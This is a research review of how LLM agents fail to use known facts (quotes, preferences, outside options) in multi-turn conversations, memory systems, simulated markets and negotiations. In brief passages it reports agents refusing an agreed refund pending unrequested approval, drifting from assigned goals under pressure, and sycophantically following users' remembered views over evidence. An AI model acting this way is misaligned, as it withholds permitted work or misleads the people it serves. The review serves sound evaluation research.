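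Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with newer models. The gap between the two versions was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. So the problem has shrunk somewhat but remains. The size of the gap also depends on the setup, since GPT-4o's gap averages about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' original results.

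Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own replies were causing the harm. They replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, a small part of the gap. Function calls gained 22.3 points, but code lost 13.3, presumably because earlier drafts are useful there. In a separate test on conversations that had gone badly, they replaced one reply at a time and let the model redo everything after it. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, though rerunning a conversation sometimes helps by luck. It made almost no difference how far back the replaced reply was.

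### The case that users and models misunderstand each other

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute Laban and colleagues' diagnosis. In their view, developers train models to be helpful, so a model that gets half a request sensibly guesses what a typical user would want. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and just supplies the next fact, which the model can easily take as approval. Leaving aside lucky guesses, their argument comes down to a product:

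P(correct answer) ≈ P(correct reading of the request) × P(correct answer, given a correct reading).

They argue that giving instructions piecemeal mainly makes the model less likely to read the request correctly. GPT-5.2 scored above 90% on complete instructions but 48.5% on piecemeal ones, even when the pieces came in a logical order. If it was equally good at carrying out the requests it read correctly in both cases, it read the piecemeal requests correctly a little over half the time.

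Liu and colleagues' remedy is a mediator, a separate model call that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant answers instead. The mediator follows a few general rules, such as taking figures only from the user's messages. Another model derives these rules by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions for the same tasks. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. With GPT-4o-mini, a system that retrieved stored facts reached only 56.5%, and a summary reached 54.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had the facts but did not know how the user wanted them applied.

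The result is useful, but it doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' explanation, because the mediator both clarifies the request and keeps the assistant from seeing its own wrong answers. Laban and colleagues would expect the second effect to help too. Liu and colleagues also argue that the conversation lacks information the model needs. By the last turn, however, it contains every piece, and the same pieces are nearly always enough when given in one message. The results of a test by Laban and colleagues on four of the tasks are even harder to explain by misunderstanding alone.

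| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message states the whole request, so the intent is as clear as in the first row. GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower, and the only difference is the earlier conversation. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models on their own single-turn answers can largely close the gap, so Liu and colleagues' claim that training alone can't close it also looks too strong.

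Still, the small average gain that Li and colleagues found suggests that a model's earlier replies also explain only part of the problem. Unclear requests probably cause many of the wrong guesses, which then do further damage because they stay in the conversation.

### What the two accounts predict for a price

Suppose the user's first message says that B has quoted 100, that switching to B would cost another 5, and that the agent should not pay more than that total. Neither account predicts much trouble at first, because the user's intent is clear and the model doesn't have to guess at missing information.

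On Laban and colleagues' account, the agent's own messages could mislead it later. If it writes at turn 40 that offers under 150 are fine, it may go on relying on that sentence instead of the user's. It should also be inconsistent, refusing 118 in some runs and accepting it in others. On Liu and colleagues' account, the risk comes from ambiguous user messages instead. "Just get it sorted this week" could mean that speed now matters more than saving 13, but it might not. Without such a message, the agent should keep using a price that the user stated clearly.

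If the first message says only that B has quoted 100, the agent is more likely to misunderstand what the number is for. Users can avoid this by stating the ceiling along with the quote.

Both accounts are based on short conversations in which each new piece of information changed the answer. Laban and colleagues found no drop in performance on a translation task where each turn added sentences to translate, so models may handle a standalone price better than their averages suggest. Neither account covers cases where the harness has deleted a quote. They also don't easily explain the Ridge Express order, in which GPT-5.6 Sol cited its old price in a message and then paid more.

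### Drift from instructions and goals

Researchers call it "goal drift" when an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Recent models seem fairly good at keeping to an explicit goal while it stays in the context window. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents in a stock-trading simulation the goal of maximizing profit for a fictional hedge fund, then pressured them to pursue something else, and recent models largely kept to the original goal. The agent in the inbox experiment also followed its instruction in every session until the harness replaced the conversation with a summary.

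The trading agents did much worse when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted. With that record in their context, they often continued the drift, though the original goal had not changed. Companies that use a cheap model for routine messages and a stronger one for large orders could run into the same problem. If the cheap model has accepted 118 twice while B's quote stood at 100, the stronger model's context will contain both the quote and a record of the cheap model ignoring it.

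## Facts held in memory but not acted on

A buying agent with seller B's quote of 100 in its notes will usually answer correctly when asked what B quoted for the item. The question tells the agent what to look up by naming the seller and the item, but an offer of 118 from another seller does not. As *Mem2ActBench* points out, most memory tests use direct questions like this. They therefore measure whether an agent can find a fact on request, not whether the fact changes what it does.

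Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, built a deliberately simple memory system that takes notes on past conversations and searches them. It roughly matched or beat much more elaborate systems on standard question-answering tests. They then gave several systems ordinary tasks that depended on an earlier remark. In one, a user mentions in passing that every public-facing part of a web service must limit how many requests it accepts, and later asks for a password-reset feature. The simple system did worse on such rules than one that stores separate short facts. In all 20 scenarios that the team checked, it had retrieved the rule and put it in the model's prompt, but the model didn't reliably apply it.

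Shopping tasks show a similar gap. In He, Wang and colleagues' *MemoryArena* (2026), an agent buys six related products in separate sessions, each of which must be compatible with the earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the full history in its prompt, got 79% of the purchases right on average but completed only 12% of the six-item bundles. Much of that drop would occur even if errors were independent, since six purchases at 79% would then all succeed only 24% of the time. Still, agents of this kind score close to the maximum on question-answering tests.

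Agents can also look up the information they need and then fail to act on it. *τ²-Retail* is a simulated customer-service test in which many tasks require a change to an order or account. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents made 88–98% of the required lookups, but the basic agent made no change in 42% of the episodes that needed one.

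Question tests can rank memory systems well when the model stays the same and the main difficulty is keeping track of information. *AMA-Bench* (2026) plugged six memory systems into the same agent and found that their question scores correlated with the agent's success at 0.96 in a text game and 0.98 in a database task. But question tests don't measure how often the model leaves a fact unused.

### When the fact never reaches the decision

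An agent that can recall a fact when asked may still fail to retrieve it when making a decision. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) tested this with facts whose relevance isn't obvious from the wording. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a recipe for macarons, which normally contain almond flour. Six memory systems recalled such facts up to 100% of the time when asked directly, but applied them in at most 14.4% of indirect cases like this one. The model used in these tests, GPT-5-mini, succeeded in 84% of the indirect cases when the researchers put the fact in its prompt.

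The systems searched their records for text resembling "macaron recipe", and the allergy reached the model in at most 12% of the indirect cases, so they failed mostly because they didn't find the fact. A rival quote should be easier to find because it names the same item as the new offer. Li and colleagues had discarded candidate tasks with such an obvious match.

Other tests also suggest that finding facts is often a bigger problem than using them. In *DyadMem* (2026), 20 models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions when given the right memories. When they had to build and search their own memories, the open-weight models averaged 47.7% and the proprietary ones 57.4%. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) attributes five in six failures of a small, old model to facts that never reached it. But both papers test question answering, where using a fact means little more than repeating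 it.

### The MERIT memory benchmark

To measure whether an agent uses a fact it has, a test must confirm that the fact was in the prompt and then check the agent's action. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, do this with the MERIT memory benchmark, which covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Its episodes come in linked groups. In one episode, a customer and the agent might agree on a partial refund of $40, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. In a later episode, they change the amount to $55. In the last, the customer asks for the agreed refund without naming the amount, and the agent succeeds only if its tool calls issue the $55 refund.

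An automatic check confirms that the amount appears nowhere in the last episode's instructions or starting data, so the agent can get it only from memory. Without memory, the main model solved none of these tasks, though it solved 83–100% of comparable tasks that didn't depend on earlier episodes. The benchmark also counts only changes made during the final episode, because some agents in early trials issued the refund too soon and then appeared to succeed later without doing anything.

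The best-known result comes from gpt-4.1-mini with a memory that searches past episodes by similarity of meaning. On tasks where the fact had changed, the search returned the latest value in 55 cases, and the agent ignored it in 25 of them (45%). With a cruder keyword search, the agent ignored it 53% of the time, so better search barely helped.

These rates may be too high. The program that measures use looks for the exact value in the agent's tool calls and can miss one that the agent has reformatted. A human annotator checked 100 episodes and disagreed with the program on seven, each time because the agent had used the value. Mishra and Mishra therefore call their ignore rates upper bounds. The correction could be large, because their agreement statistic, a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, implies that the program marked about 14 of the 100 episodes as unused and the annotator overruled it on half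 of those. For the 55 cases, however, the program was probably more accurate. The success rates for that memory type work out to 30 successes in 60 tasks, which matches the number of uses the program counted.

"Ignore" is also slightly misleading, because the search often returned the old and new values together, without dates to show which was newer. The agent then averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one. An agent that finds two undated quotes from B, 112 and 100, has the same problem. In tasks that required several facts, agents tended to use only those closest to the wording of the request. Even with complete transcripts of the earlier episodes, gpt-4.1-mini left facts unused in up to half of these cases.

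### Results by type of memory

Mishra and Mishra compared four main ways of carrying facts from one episode to the next. The agent can receive full transcripts of earlier episodes, the results of a similarity search, a summary that a model rewrites after each episode, or a list of facts in which new values replace old ones. The table gives the share of tasks with a changed fact that each model solved. These figures are averages over the three areas, except for Claude Sonnet 5, which they tested only on customer support.

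| Memory type | gpt-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity search | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Rewritten summary | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fact list | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Unlike transcripts, summaries and fact lists, similarity search doesn't make it clear which value is the latest, and its results were erratic. With similarity search, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% or more of the support and IT tasks but only 30% of the personal-assistant tasks. With gpt-4.1-mini, success on the support tasks ranged from 45% to 90% across three repetitions. A hybrid of search and fact list did worse than the fact list alone in all three areas, because the search reintroduced outdated values.

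The other types also have weaknesses. Full transcripts cost about twice as much per episode as the fact list on the easiest support tasks, and with full transcripts gpt-4.1-mini solved only 60% of the support tasks that needed several facts. A fact list depends on how the facts are extracted. When a language model replaced handwritten extraction rules, success on IT tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%.

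A list that keeps only the latest value works for a quote that the seller has revised, but not for a purchase history. After the Ridge Express order, such a list would have replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's old price of ¥103.11 with ¥116.74, and the agent would have lost its best argument for a lower price.

### Preferences that the agent could state but didn't apply

*Know It, Act on It*, from July 2026, tests whether agents can recall a fact and whether they use that same fact in a task. It evaluates 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users. For one user with a pollen allergy, the recall question is "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The paired task asks for a picnic location and a packing list. The agent passes this task if its answer takes better account of the allergy than the same model's answer without any memory.

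The best systems applied at most about two-thirds of the preferences they recalled correctly. GPT-4o-mini, with the whole history in its prompt, applied 16.3%. Adding Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations, raised this to 54.6%. In the other 722 cases, GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 could state the preference but didn't apply it.

The researchers reran each of these cases with the original conversation in the prompt. If the agent now passed, they classified the case as a retrieval failure. If not, they added the preference in plain words, such as "This user has a pollen allergy." They classified the case as a comprehension failure if the agent then passed, and as an application failure if it still failed.

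| How the user had expressed the preference | Cases | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied by behavior | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| Total | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

Stating the preference plainly fixed all but about one in six failures. But the "comprehension" label is doubtful, at least for preferences that users had stated directly, because a sentence such as "every spring I get hay fever from pollen" is easy to understand. The plain statement probably helped partly because it was shorter and harder to overlook. If so, some of the failures in the middle column should count as failures to use a fact that was in view.

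*We Are What We Remember* (2026), which studies memory in conversations with fictional characters, reports a roughly similar share of retrieval failures. Its researchers inspected 100 failed responses and found that in 36 of them, the fact hadn't reached the model.

A seller's quote is most like a directly stated preference, so the first row is the best guide to how an agent might fail to use one. It suggests that failing to retrieve the quote would be the most common problem. The comparison is loose, because planning a picnic around an allergy takes some background knowledge, while using a quote takes only subtraction. Health preferences had the lowest rate of use in the study, and the researchers think this is because applying them takes more specialized knowledge.

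### Remembered facts that should not decide

Agents also make the opposite error of following a memory over better evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error and is named after sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In one kind of task, the user has a favorite laptop, but another laptop has better specifications for the stated purpose. A purchasing agent makes this error if it picks the usual supplier because the user has always liked it, although the user asked for the cheapest equivalent.

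On factual questions, where a user's past remarks shouldn't count as evidence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and 56–63% with one of the memory systems. When memory and evidence conflicted and the whole conversation was in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the memory in 40% of cases, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did so in 99%.

Xiang and colleagues also tested preferences that had changed. A memory system called A-Mem gave Qwen3-8B both the old and the new preference in almost every case, but the model answered correctly only 24% of the time. Competing values caused the same difficulty in the MERIT memory benchmark. Across three memory systems, 61–62% of Qwen3-8B's errors occurred after the relevant memory was retrieved.

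A developer who only wants an agent to use its memory more will therefore fix some errors and cause others. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCalib*, set a better target by giving each fact one of three proper levels of influence. It should control the answer, have limited influence, or have none. In the buying example:

- B's standing quote of 100 should control the decision to refuse 118.
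- This seller's own price of 100 last month should have limited influence, enough to justify a counteroffer.
- A lapsed quote, or a quote for a different item, should have no influence on the price the agent accepts.

Relying on the wrong fact can cost more than ignoring the right one. Paying 118 while B's quote stands wastes 13, but refusing 118 because of a lapsed quote can cost the buyer its whole gain of 32. Let q be the chance that the quote still stands. If the agent can't check it or return to the first seller, walking away is worth 45q on average and accepting is worth 32, so the agent should walk away only if

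q > 32/45 ≈ 0.71.

Most of the models Cao and colleagues tested gave facts too much influence more often than too little, but all of them made both errors. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, yet it gave every fact its proper influence in only 28% of responses. It gave at least one fact too much influence in 53% of responses and at least one too little in 36%. Each response involved several facts, so a perfect score was hard to get, and the models ran without their reasoning modes. Common training methods reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

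Telling models to be careful has had mixed results. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When the model had the full conversation, this instruction raised its accuracy by 31.6 points on tasks where memory conflicted with evidence. But across the setups, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personal preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse on average in every setup.

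*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had more success with an instruction that told models to apply suitable preferences and leave out unsuitable ones. Its test has models write formal messages for users who like jokes or emojis. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of applying unsuitable preferences fell from 86% to 13%, while its rate of applying suitable ones fell by only 4 points. All ten models in the study could recall every preference, so the errors weren't caused by forgetting.

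In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the four largest models all applied 87–89% of the suitable preferences, but their rates of unsuitable use ranged from 41% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some models evidently distinguish suitable from unsuitable preferences better than others, so the tradeoff between missing suitable preferences and applying unsuitable ones isn't fixed. This doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that models simply apply all preferences more or less strongly, whether suitable or not.

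### Whether stronger models show the same pattern

The most striking numbers come from weak or dated models. The ignore rate of 0.45 is for gpt-4.1-mini, from 2025, and the 722 cases are for GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, made far more errors on *MemSyco-Bench* than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *Know It, Act on It*, Gemini 3.1 Flash applied 57% of the preferences it recalled, while GPT-4o applied 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best but still failed to apply about a third.

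Newer models don't always do better. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75% of the support tasks with similarity search, compared with 90% for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, though each figure rests on only about 20 tasks. Sonnet 5 made no errors with transcripts, summaries or the fact list, which suggests that its errors with similarity search came from failing to tell old values from new ones.

With full transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 75% of the support tasks. In the ones it failed, it quoted the agreed refund but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the increase was a series of chat messages. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct for a real support agent, but a benchmark that checks only the tool call counts it as a failure.

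*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026), the largest study of a current model, followed a programming agent running on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna through 8,000 episodes. A second model judged whether each memory was relevant and whether it had affected the agent's later actions. The agent left 51–80% of the relevant memories unused, depending on the memory system. It solved about 73% of its tasks with or without memory.

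That range measures something different from the ignore rate of 0.45, so it isn't necessarily worse. Tasks in the MERIT memory benchmark are impossible without the fact, whereas the programming agent could usually manage without its memories, and many of the unused ones repeated what it already knew. In an average delivery, 71.5–98.6% of the entries were also irrelevant, so the agent had good reason not to rely on its memory much. When it acted on an entry, Xu and colleagues judged the result helpful in 421 cases and harmful in 16, with no effect or no clear verdict in the other 277.

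## First offers, visible prices and alternatives left uncompared

Suppose a buying agent asks several sellers about the same item. Seller A replies first and asks for 118. A minute later, seller B quotes 100, and switching to B would cost another 5. If the agent has already paid A by then, it has overpaid by 13, but it hasn't ignored B's offer, because it bought before it knew B's price. If B's quote had arrived but the agent never opened the message, it failed to look. The agent neglected a known outside option only if both prices were in its context window when it bought. Several well-known results on shopping agents don't establish which of these cases applies.

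### The advantage of replying first

Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a simulated market with AI agents on both sides in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). A customer's agent might need to order crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It can search for businesses, message them, fetch their replies and pay. The businesses' agents answer questions and send order proposals with prices. A second version of the market replaces restaurants with contractors. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the team ran each experiment five times.

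An order counts only if it includes everything the customer asked for. The customer's gain is

V × F − P,

where V is twice the average price of the requested items, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price paid. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable order at $9 is worth 22 − 9 = $13 to the customer, and an unsuitable one at the same price loses $9.

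One experiment tested whether the order in which proposals arrived affected which one a model chose. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary, reports how often each model chose the first, second and third proposal.

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
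| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 was the least affected. In the contractor market, it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. All these rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 15 purchases. That is still enough to establish the effect, because if order made no difference, even GPT-4.1 would have only about a 3% chance of taking the first proposal 9 or more times out of 15.

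The size of the effect is less certain. Bansal and colleagues put the first proposal's advantage at 10 to 30 times, but the largest ratio of first-proposal to third-proposal choices in the table is 14, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1's ratio was 4.5. The ratio is undefined for models that never chose a third proposal.

They also describe the result as an advantage for speed over quality, but don't report that the later proposals were better. In a companion test that varied the order of the search results, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were identical too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures what sways shopping agents, found that they default to the first option when the content gives them little basis for choosing. For the same reason, *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents' preferences, requires a model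 to overcome this effect before its choices count as evidence of what it prefers.

### Whether the agents had seen the other proposals

In most cases, the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* probably hadn't read a rival proposal when they paid. According to Microsoft, the models accepted the first proposal without waiting for others, and Bansal said in a talk on the paper that the agents "never even looked at the alternatives." An agent in this market sees replies only when it fetches them, so a rival proposal could have been unsent, sent but unread, or already in the agent's context at the time of payment. *Magentic Marketplace* doesn't report how many purchases fell into each group, so the experiment is good evidence that agents stop looking early but weak evidence that they ignore offers they have read.

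Another of their experiments suggests that some of these models do compare alternatives. The researchers gave each customer's agent the three businesses that best matched its request, so the agents didn't have to search. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers, and beat a random choice among businesses that met every requirement. An agent that always paid the first suitable business to reply would have done about as well as random choice, unless the cheaper businesses happened to reply first.

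The two findings may be compatible. An agent can ask several businesses for their prices by text message and then request a formal proposal only from the cheapest. It would then accept the first proposal it received, even though it had already compared prices. The published results don't show how often this happened.

Stopping early seems to do more damage when the agent has many options. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell with every model, including by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, and its results also got worse. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so the earliest proposals are more likely to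 be poor. The extra messages also fill the context window.

In a transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent compares the opening bids correctly and still chooses badly. It is selling an item with a list price of $34.99, and three buyers open with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The agent picks the highest bidder and never talks to the other two. The buyer it picked could have paid up to $25.40, but one of the others could have paid up to $40.11. The experimenters had deliberately kept the opening bids close together so that they revealed almost nothing about the buyers' budgets. Without talking to the other two buyers, the agent couldn't have known what its outside options were worth.

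### Opening prices as anchors

An opening price can also affect an agent that does negotiate. Suppose the seller opens at 140 in one run and 160 in another, with everything else the same. The buyer's ceiling should be 105 in both, since B's quote hasn't changed. A buyer that raises its ceiling because the seller opened higher is making a mistake.

A sensible buyer might make a higher counteroffer when the opening price is higher, because a high opening price may be a sign that the seller won't go as low. If a buyer agent bids 90 after an opening price of 140 and 98 after one of 160, its bid rises by 40% of the difference between the opening prices. Whether 40% is too much depends on how well opening prices in that market predict the price a seller will finally accept. So evidence that agents' offers follow an opening price doesn't by itself show that the agents are irrational.

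The best-known experiment on this is a 2025 study by Takenami and colleagues, presented at EMNLP, a language processing conference. They instructed seller agents to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations. The language models were susceptible to it, as people are, but reasoning models were less so, which suggests that working through a decision at length weakens the effect. The agents' assigned personality traits made no clear difference.

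*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that agents in a market where several of them post offers to buy and sell anchor on the first offer without being told to. The first agent to act asks for a profit that varies widely from run to run. Later agents on the same side have to improve on that offer to get a deal, so their prices stay close to it. But the other side's opening offers also cluster around it, so buyers start high if the first seller does, even though the rules don't require this.

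Because the first offer varies so much between runs, it is partly noise, and the buyers would do better to give it less weight. It still gives them some information, because it is the only price they have seen. A better test would also give the agents a firm rival quote and check whether the first offer still changes the highest price they accept. Despite its name, the AnchorRatio from the year-long shop simulation can't show this, because it compares only an agent's own past prices.

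### Low prices and hidden quality

Price can dominate a decision even when the agent looks at every supplier. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The shop sells 96 products, each available from five suppliers that differ in price, quality and delivery time. The agent can look up a supplier's price, but it can only judge quality indirectly, from the supplier's return rate and customer reviews, which both get worse when quality is low.

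Across all runs, the agents picked the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and the highest-quality one 21.5% of the time. Picking at random from the five suppliers would select the highest-quality one 20% of the time, so the agents' choices were hardly related to quality.

The best-quality supplier isn't always the right choice, of course. A better standard is profit after returns, since the simulation deducts returned goods from revenue. Take an item that sells for 150. One supplier charges 100 and customers return 13% of its units, while another charges 105 and they return 2%. Leaving aside any resale of returned goods, the expected profit per unit is

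- 0.87 × 150 − 100 = 30.50 from the cheaper supplier,
- 0.98 × 150 − 105 = 42.00 from the dearer one.

The prices are invented, but the return rates are realistic for this simulation. Customers returned 6% to 13% of the goods in the models' best runs, compared with 2% under Zhang and colleagues' rule-based benchmark policy. That policy finished with a net worth of about 131,500, while the best model, GPT-5.5, finished with about 24,400. The gap somewhat exaggerates the models' mistakes, because the policy could read data inside the simulator that the agents couldn't. Errors in pricing and stocking also contributed to the gap.

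Zhang and colleagues recorded what each agent looked up before it placed an order or changed a price, which helps to distinguish facts the agent never looked up from facts it ignored. Grok 4.3 never checked every kind of evidence that the researchers considered critical, so its poor choices could easily come from missing information. GPT-5.5 checked all of them before 97% of its actions. Yet even in their best runs, none of the models, including GPT-5.5, chose the top-quality supplier more than about 35% of the time.

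GPT-5.5 is therefore more likely to have had the evidence and not used it. This is still uncertain because the measure records whether the agent queried each kind of evidence, and one query about returns might not cover all five suppliers. Zhang and colleagues think the agents looked up quality less consistently than price and also made too little use of what they found. They describe their analysis as diagnostic, not as proof of what caused the failures.

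### When looking has a cost

An agent that skips a lookup may be saving effort sensibly. Suppose a buyer has an offer of 118 and no other quotes, and thinks there is a 50% chance that another seller would charge 100. If switching sellers costs 5, the lower price would save the buyer 13, so asking for a quote is worth 0.5 × 13 = 6.50 on average. The buyer should therefore request the quote if doing so costs 2, but not if it costs 10.

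Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built a shopping test called Tool-Lab that varies this cost. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight models chose between coffee products. The models had to request each detail, such as price or package weight, separately. In some sessions, each request carried a simulated $10 charge. The instruction either asked for the lowest price by weight or described the goal more vaguely. The table gives the average share of sessions in which a model chose the coffee with the lowest unit price.

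| Instruction | Free lookups | $10 per lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

With the vague instruction and the charge, the models often didn't request the weight, which is needed to work out a unit price. They also skipped the cents, which the test listed separately from the dollars. Splitting a price this way is odd, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with dollars and cents together, and the models could still leave out the weight.

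In most of these failures, therefore, the models didn't seek the facts they needed. It isn't clear that this was a mistake. Few bags of coffee differ in value by $10, so a shopper who had to pay that much for each detail would be right to stop early. A vague goal may also allow other reasons to prefer a coffee that isn't the cheapest by weight. The more useful finding for developers is that telling the models exactly what to minimize removed most of the drop, and they then usually paid for the facts they needed.

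When lookups were free and the instruction was specific, the models chose the wrong coffee in only 6% of sessions on average. They may have skipped a detail in some of those, so the other kind of failure, choosing wrongly despite having the right figures, occurred in at most 6%. The task was simple, with only a few numbers to compare, and an agent with a long history of supplier messages could well do worse.

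An agent can search more thoroughly than a person would and still miss a good offer because of where it appears. In Wadi and Ma (2026), *Does Rank Still Matter?*, five models shopped from ranked lists in 7,000 sessions. They inspected more listings than human shoppers do, but were least likely to open the ones in the middle of the list.

### Similar mistakes in people

People also neglect alternatives that they know about. Shane Frederick and colleagues published the standard experiments in 2009 as *Opportunity Cost Neglect*. In one of them, participants imagined that they could buy an appealing video for $14.99. 75% said they would buy it when the other option was simply not to buy it, but only 55% did when that option also mentioned keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. Everyone already knew that unspent money can buy something else, so the reminder only made them think of a fact they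 had not been considering.

This looks a lot like an agent that can state B's price when asked but doesn't use it when another seller asks for 118. But the participants' alternative was vague, since they could spend the $14.99 on almost anything, and reasonable people can disagree about what that is worth. B's quote is a specific price for the same item, so neglecting it is a clearer error and, in principle, a much easier one to avoid.

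Persuasion can also sway agents that have looked at the alternatives. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) put agents in an online shop and varied prices, ratings and nudges, which are cues meant to steer a choice without changing what is on offer. The agents were told to visit every open product page and store the useful details before adding the best product to the cart, but their choices still shifted substantially. It is reasonable for a lower price or a better rating to make a product more attractive. A nudge shouldn't matter, because an agent that followed its instructions would have had the details of each product in its notes, and the nudge didn't change them.

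Cherep and colleagues point out that the agents were strongly biased even though they lack the cognitive limits that shape human biases. A person may settle for the first acceptable offer because comparing ten is tiring. A language model doesn't get tired, though its accuracy drops as its context window fills. Some of its habits may come from training instead. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* attributes the untrained seller's behavior to an agreeableness common in language models, which makes them favor closing any deal over getting a good one. Models also learn from human writing, so they could pick up the pattern of a human bias without its original cause.

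Agents' behavior differs too much from that of hurried human shoppers to treat the two alike. *A Cue's Hidden Price* found that agents responded to some persuasive cues and not others, and the cues that worked were not the ones classic persuasion research would predict. The effects also varied by model. A remedy that works on people, such as the reminder about the $14.99, may work on an agent too, but researchers have to test it on each model.

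## Bargaining with a known alternative and walking away

An agent that has found a rival quote should refuse any worse offer. In bargaining theory, a good alternative also improves the negotiated price only in some cases, though many people expect it to do so generally. Researchers who overlook this can count an agent's failure to get a better price as a mistake when it isn't one.

### What an outside option should change

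Suppose that a buyer and a seller have 100 to divide, and that the buyer could get 30 by going elsewhere. One common rule gives the buyer its 30 first and then splits the remaining 70, so the buyer ends up with 65. The outside option principle gives it only 50. By leaving, the buyer would give up 50 to get 30, so the seller has no reason to take the threat seriously. If the option is worth 60, the threat is real, and the seller has to offer 60 to keep the buyer at the table. (Splitting the rest would give the buyer 80.) When both sides are equally patient, the buyer therefore gets

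max(50, value of its outside option).

The 50 comes from a model in which the two sides take turns making offers and a deal loses value with each round of delay. Suppose a deal in the next round is worth 90% of the same deal now, and call the proposer's share x. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth 0.9x now. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x and keeps 100 − 0.9x. Setting this equal to x gives 52.6 for the proposer and 47.4 for the responder, and both shares approach 50 as the loss from delay shrinks. A responder with an outside option worth 30 stays because 47.4 is more.

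Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this model with one in which the parties want to settle because the talks might collapse at any moment. Both models lead to the Nash bargaining solution, a formula that splits whatever the parties gain over a "disagreement point." The correct disagreement point depends on why the parties want to settle. If the buyer gets the 30 only by choosing to leave, the disagreement point excludes it and the buyer gets 50. If the buyer would get the 30 after a collapse that nobody chose, the disagreement point includes it and the buyer gets 65.

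*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared the predictions of the outside option principle and the conventional rule in a bargaining experiment. The principle holds that an outside option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would leave to take it, and it performed well against the conventional rule.

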